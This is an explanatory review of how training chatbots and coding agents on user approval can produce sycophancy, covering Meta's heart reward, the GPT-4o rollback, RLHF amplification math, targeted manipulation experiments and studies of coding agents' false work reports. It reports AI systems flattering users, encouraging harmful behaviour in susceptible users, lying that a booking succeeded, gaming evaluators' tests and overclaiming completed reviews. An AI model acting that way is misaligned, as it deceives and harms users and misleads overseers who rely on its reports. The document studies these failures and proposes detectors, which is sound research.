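| Mouse data | An estimate of which answer the user prefers | Reading time has several meanings | 59 paid workers | No |

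Echo has the most realistic test but the weakest comparison. The chat experiments have better controls, but they rely mostly on old conversations and on language models as judges. An experiment that randomly assigned developers to Echo's model or to one trained on the same amount of ordinary company code would combine a realistic test with better controls.

Coding agents may offer the best opportunity for learning from messages, since Baumann and colleagues found that users often push back. Self-distillation could turn one complaint into scores for thousands of tokens, and might pick out the command that caused the problem. But the model would have to identify that command from a message such as "the login page is broken now", possibly many steps after the mistake. If it picked the wrong one, training would penalise useful steps. Echo's approach faces a similar problem. A project may change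 for days after an agent's edit, and Dong and colleagues expect it to be hard to tell which suggestion led to which part of the final code. None of these papers tests its method on sessions with a coding agent.

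## Chat assistants trained on user approval

A developer who accepts a bad code suggestion may find out when the code runs. Many answers from a general chatbot, such as advice or encouragement, are never tested this way, so a user's reaction mainly shows whether they liked the answer. Training on these reactions can produce sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong.

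### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, which the company calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to earn more hearts. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, but hearts were more closely linked than thumbs-up ratings to whether new users were still active in their second week. People who enjoy chatting may give more hearts and also come back more often, so this link does not show that better answers caused both.

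Han and colleagues used a million examples to train a separate model that predicts the chance that a reply gets a heart, rather than training the chatbot directly on the hearts. This let them score new replies without showing them to anyone. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests.

Han and colleagues then used the predicted chance of a heart as one of three rewards. The other two, helpfulness and safety, were based on the judgements of paid annotators and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The researchers trained three models, with a weight on hearts of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and tested each on users with at least a million prompts.

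| Outcome | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from live users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% rise means only about 280 more per million prompts. The 95% confidence interval is 19% to 37% for that result and 1% to 19% for the smaller gain. Both intervals assume that prompts are independent, but some users probably gave several hearts. If these repeat hearts raised the variance by just 17%, the smaller gain would no longer be statistically significant.

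The trained models were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The model with the highest weight also began ending conversations for no reason, and repeated its goodbyes when a user typed gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often give one as they leave, so the model learned to say goodbye without the pleasant conversation that normally comes first.

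Even if each farewell doubled the chance of a heart, the extra farewells would have raised the total by only about 2%, so most of the increase must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone. The predictor's average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two trained models, which matches the real increases within their margins of error. Users liked the replies more, but Han and colleagues found that the predictor was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so a higher score did not mean a more accurate answer.

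Each reward also had its own set of prompts, so a needless farewell to an ordinary user apparently did not lower the model's helpfulness reward. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when a reply is also helpful enough, but they did not test this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, describes how OpenAI trained the model and decided to release it.

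The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had reacted well.

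The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and patterns of use. If flattery earns more thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will do well in a test that counts them. Microsoft's Copilot experiments at least measured retained code as well as accepted suggestions.

Employees gave a less favourable account of the warnings. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times, four of them said users were more likely to return daily to this version, known internally as HH. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal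 tests, but the employees' account suggests that the problem was much better understood before release.

On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the restored version had problems with sycophancy too. If so, the new thumbs reward cannot have been the only cause of the sycophancy.

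OpenAI did not establish which change made the model more sycophantic. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports results from training the same model without the thumbs reward, which would have been the most direct test.

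After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also scored GPT-5's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In early live tests, sycophantic answers were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. A later update, described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, drew on more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. Training therefore seems to reduce sycophancy once a company measures it.

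### How a slight preference for agreement grows

OpenAI's suspicion about thumbs ratings is plausible because ratings of another chatbot show a similar bias. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. The share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average in conversations where Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion.

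The share was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was below average when users had acted against their own values on the assistant's advice, probably because many of them had already expressed regret. A rating can reflect harm only if the user has noticed it. The study cannot show how the same people would have rated a more candid answer, so it does not prove that the validation itself caused the approval.

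Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. In an idealised case, training changes the original policy π₀ into

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

where x is the user's message, y is a possible reply, r is the reward and β is the strength of the training. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

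Suppose a user says something false. The original model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Agreement earns a reward of 0.6 and a correction earns 0.5. With β at 5, the trained model agrees 29% of the time. With β at 20, it agrees 65% of the time, although the difference in reward is still only 0.1. Training has less effect on a model that almost always corrected the user to begin with. If it originally agreed 0.1% of the time, training with β at 20 would raise that only to 0.7%.

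The formula also shows how an extra reward could make agreeing with users score higher than correcting them, as OpenAI believes happened. Suppose the main reward scores corrections 0.1 higher than agreement, while thumbs ratings score agreement 0.3 higher. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total reward, corrections still score 0.02 higher overall. At 30%, agreement scores 0.02 higher, so more training makes the model more sycophantic instead of less.

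Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its original level. To apply it, a company has to recognise when a user's claim is false, which is much easier for arithmetic than for a user's account of a quarrel.

### A few users who are easily swayed

Companies can detect sycophancy relatively easily if a model flatters everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could produce a model that misbehaves only with certain people. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, collecting new ratings after each update.

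In one setting, users asked a chatbot for advice about problems such as drug use or violent urges. In the main version, only 2% of users gave positive ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background details suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the effect did not depend on these particular details.

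A simple calculation shows why training on user approval favours a model that gives harmful encouragement only to susceptible users. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and that 30% of them approve of honest advice and 90% approve of harmful encouragement. Among all other users, the figures are 80% and 10%. Honest advice for everyone earns 79.0% approval, and harmful encouragement for everyone earns 11.6%. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving everyone else honest advice earns 80.2%. In an A/B test, this harmful model would score slightly higher than the honest one.

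Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. The model scored the same for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the system returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which was harder to detect.

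The experiment shows what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that one of their other settings was unrealistic. They found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights, but all of these models are small and old by current standards. A direct replication with real users would raise ethical problems, and none seems to have appeared. The Claude ratings support one part of the argument, that some real users approve of answers that confirm false beliefs.

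### What compilers and tests add

Code offers evidence that does not depend on whether the user liked it. A compiler rejects invalid code within seconds, a test can fail within minutes, and a developer may delete a bad function the next day. Shapira and colleagues point out that when a reward comes from such checks, a bias towards bad answers means somebody specified the check wrongly. Engineers can then correct the check. A reward learned from people's preferences will reproduce any bias in those preferences, even if engineers build it exactly as intended.

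Software conversations are also less likely to involve the kind of influence that *Who's in Charge?* measured. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, fewer than 1% of those about software showed moderate or severe potential for this influence, compared with about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle.

Checks catch only the faults they cover. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes models trained on human approval, including for programming tasks. Training made the models better at passing inspection without making their programs correct. They learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test their evaluators had designed. Their programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

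The evidence must also arrive before the company calculates the reward. With feedback as quick as Cursor's, a crash within the hour can lower the reward, but a security flaw discovered six months later comes too late to affect it. For faults that take this long to appear, user approval is not a much better signal of quality for code than it is for advice.

### When a coding agent reports on its own work

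A coding agent also writes prose to explain its changes and tell the user whether the task is finished, and no compiler checks those statements. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which an agent said its change would create some missing database tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code had discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

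Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions, against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Transluce found agents overselling their success in far fewer sessions, 1.8%. The difference is probably in part because Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted after users challenged them, 69% overstated success.

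*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. About 23% involved an inaccurate report by the agent. The episodes became less frequent overall between 2024 and 2026, but a growing share of them involved inaccurate reports. The study counts only the inaccuracies that developers noticed and complained about, which are the only ones that a reward based on complaints could penalise.

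In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks that were long but feasible. In 68% of runs, the agent did not open every file it was supposed to review. In 80% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or did not mention that it had skipped files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

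None of these studies shows that users' approval caused the false reports. Smyth and colleagues distinguish overclaiming from sycophancy because their prompts expressed no opinion for the agent to agree with. Simulated training could also be responsible, since a grader that accepts a confident summary as true rewards the summary rather than the work. The GPT-5 system card says that models can learn to trick fallible graders. To counter this, OpenAI gave GPT-5 impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. In a test with impossible coding tasks, GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 17% of the time, compared with 47% for the earlier model o3. The two models differ in other ways, so the new reward may not explain the whole improvement.

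Live training on complaints could nevertheless add to the pressure. Suppose an agent has failed at a task, and each complaint lowers its reward by 1 point. If it admits the failure, 70% of users complain, so its average reward is −0.7. If it claims success, only 40% of users discover the truth and complain before the company calculates the reward, so the average is −0.4. Training would then favour the false claim, much as it did in the booking experiment.

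Unlike a chatbot giving personal advice, a coding agent leaves a detailed record of its work that a program can compare with the agent's report. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to make this comparison. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. If such a detector caught 80% of the false claims in the example above, and the agent lost another point for each one caught, claiming success would earn −1.2 points on average. The agent would then do better by admitting the failure, even though most users would still complain.
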